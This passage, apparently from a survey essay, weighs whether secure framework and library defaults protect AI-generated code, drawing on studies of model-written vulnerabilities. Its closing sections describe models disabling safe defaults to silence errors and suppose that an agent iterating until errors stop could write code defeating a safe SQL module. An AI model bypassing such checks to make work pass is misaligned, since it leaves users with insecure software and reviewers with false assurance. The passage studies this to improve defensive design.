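That last result doesn't show that defaults matter. Popular frameworks probably appear more often in the training data, and they don't necessarily have many built-in protections. Flask and Express, for example, are about as popular as Django but leave more to the programmer. The share of programs that both work and are secure also falls when a model writes fewer working programs. Estimates for single frameworks are imprecise because o3-mini wrote only 28 programs for each, one per task. A rate of 35% would therefore have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

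*When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) examined AI-generated Chrome extensions, small programs that have to fit into the browser's framework. The code worked, but even advanced models introduced vulnerabilities in 18% to 50% of scenarios. The study recommends training models on framework-specific security examples, since avoiding isolated vulnerabilities doesn't make a complete application secure.

The Rust experiment is a closer parallel to the comparison of Python libraries, because its two libraries also leave the programmer few decisions. Most attempts didn't compile, but those that compiled rarely misused a key or a nonce. Similarly, people using Keyczar produced few working solutions, but most of those were secure.

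The Rust libraries still left the program to choose the nonce, as did the version of PyNaCl that Acar and colleagues tested. A library that generates the nonce itself would have prevented the nonce reuse in Gemini's program. But the Rust experiment can't show how much its libraries helped, because the models didn't do the same tasks with a more complicated library.

### What a default can't decide

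A library can set the cipher for every program that uses it, but each project has to define its own access rules, such as which employees may read which invoices. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, measured how much security code this leaves to individual projects. They examined about 2.1 million lines of code in nine large Java systems, including Signal's server and the web server Tomcat, and marked 183,395 lines (about 9%) that implemented or used a security feature. One author did the marking and included doubtful cases, so the true share may be lower.

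Projects tended to use outside libraries for standard functions such as encryption. Access control and session management needed far more of the project's own code, and in some systems access control was spread through large parts of the program. Even features that relied on a library needed substantial code to connect it to the rest of the system.

If defaults protect generated code, flaws that frameworks prevent automatically should be rarer than flaws whose prevention requires a decision. Some of the evidence fits. When professional developers built a user-management system with GPT-5.2, the two largest groups of weaknesses before their training were in authentication and authorization. In Rashidi's study, half of the relevant programs fetched any URL a user supplied. The addresses a program should be allowed to reach depend on the program, so a framework can't set them by default.

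The experiment with free and paid Gemini doesn't fit this pattern. Few of the AI-assisted programs were open to SQL injection, but most were open to cross-site scripting, even though many web frameworks prevent the usual kind by turning special characters in users' text into harmless ones. The task may partly explain this result. Users of the application saved links to websites, and converting characters doesn't stop a link whose address is itself a script.

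The low rate of SQL injection is also weaker evidence that secure defaults work than it looks. Python's ordinary database functions accept any text as a command, so the unsafe version is as easy to write as the safe one. A more likely reason that models avoid SQL injection is that their training data contains many parameterized queries. Command injection may be a case where a secure default failed to help. Python's standard functions for running commands avoid the system shell unless the program turns it on, yet Semgrep raised far more command injection alerts on model-written Python functions than on human ones. The alerts don't show how many of the model-written functions turned the shell on.

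*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tests agents on real projects, covering 79 types of weakness, and reports that different models and agents did well on different types. But its tasks come from vulnerabilities that human developers introduced and later repaired. A flaw that a framework prevents automatically rarely becomes a vulnerability that developers have to repair, so the benchmark probably contains unusually many flaws that no default covers. In some tasks the agent has to write the protection itself, such as a function that verifies passwords, so it can't rely on a default.

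These studies also used different tasks and models, so they can't show whether the flaws that frameworks cover have become rarer over time.

Fail-safe defaults can still help with decisions that are up to the project. A framework can refuse every request until the program specifies who may make it. Similarly, once a project turns on row-level security for a table in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, ordinary users can read only the rows that some rule allows. A forgotten rule then causes an error or an empty page, which somebody will notice. But a rule that lets everyone read everything makes the page work again, and an ordinary test won't reveal the mistake.

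### When a default gets in the way

A secure default protects a program only if the code leaves it on. When a default causes an error, switching it off is often the quickest way to make the program run, and models write code that does this. The wildcard origins in Rashidi's study lifted a restriction that browsers apply by default. Copilot's function that accepted every certificate overrode a safe default in Java.

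Green and Smith's advice that incorrect use should cause a visible error therefore has a drawback, because such errors also lead developers to look for an empty certificate check. The error does more good if the safe repair is as easy to find as the unsafe one, which supports Kern's rule that the message should point to a safe alternative. Such messages may work even better for agents than for people, because an agent receives them as text while it works and can act on them immediately.

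The safe option also has to be available, and bcrypt wasn't available to the student who couldn't import it. A slow hash built into the language or framework avoids the import problem, but only if the model uses it.

Another objection is that models will use an old API over a new one because their training data contains more of it. People have a similar problem when search results are out of date, as with PyCrypto and DES. Newer models choose outdated algorithms less often than GPT-4 did, which suggests that the problem fades once enough newer code exists. A library released last month has little such code, and the models in the Rust experiment often called functions that didn't exist.

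A company's private modules are the extreme case, because no public model has trained on them. When asked for a database query, a model will probably pass an ordinary string to the safe module, and the program won't compile. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this kind of failure, because someone has to deal with it before the program can run. With an ordinary database library, a model that builds the command by joining strings would produce a working program with a vulnerability. Checked examples should help a model use the private module, as they helped with Java's security APIs in the retrieval experiment.

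It is less certain that an agent would use the safe module as its designers intended. Kern describes how a programmer could get around `TrustedSqlString` by writing a function that rebuilds any text letter by letter from a table of fixed letters. The code would compile, and SQL injection would be possible again. He writes that this hasn't been a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. The system is meant to prevent honest mistakes, not to stop a programmer determined to get around it.

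That assumption needs testing for agents. An agent that keeps revising its code until the errors stop might produce such a function without intending harm, and a developer who reads little of the agent's work might not notice. Google's list of exceptions offers some protection if only the security experts can change it. But a small team of experts can support thousands of developers because those developers almost never need to write risky code themselves. If agents asked for exceptions much more often than people do, the experts would have to delay a lot of work or approve requests with less care.
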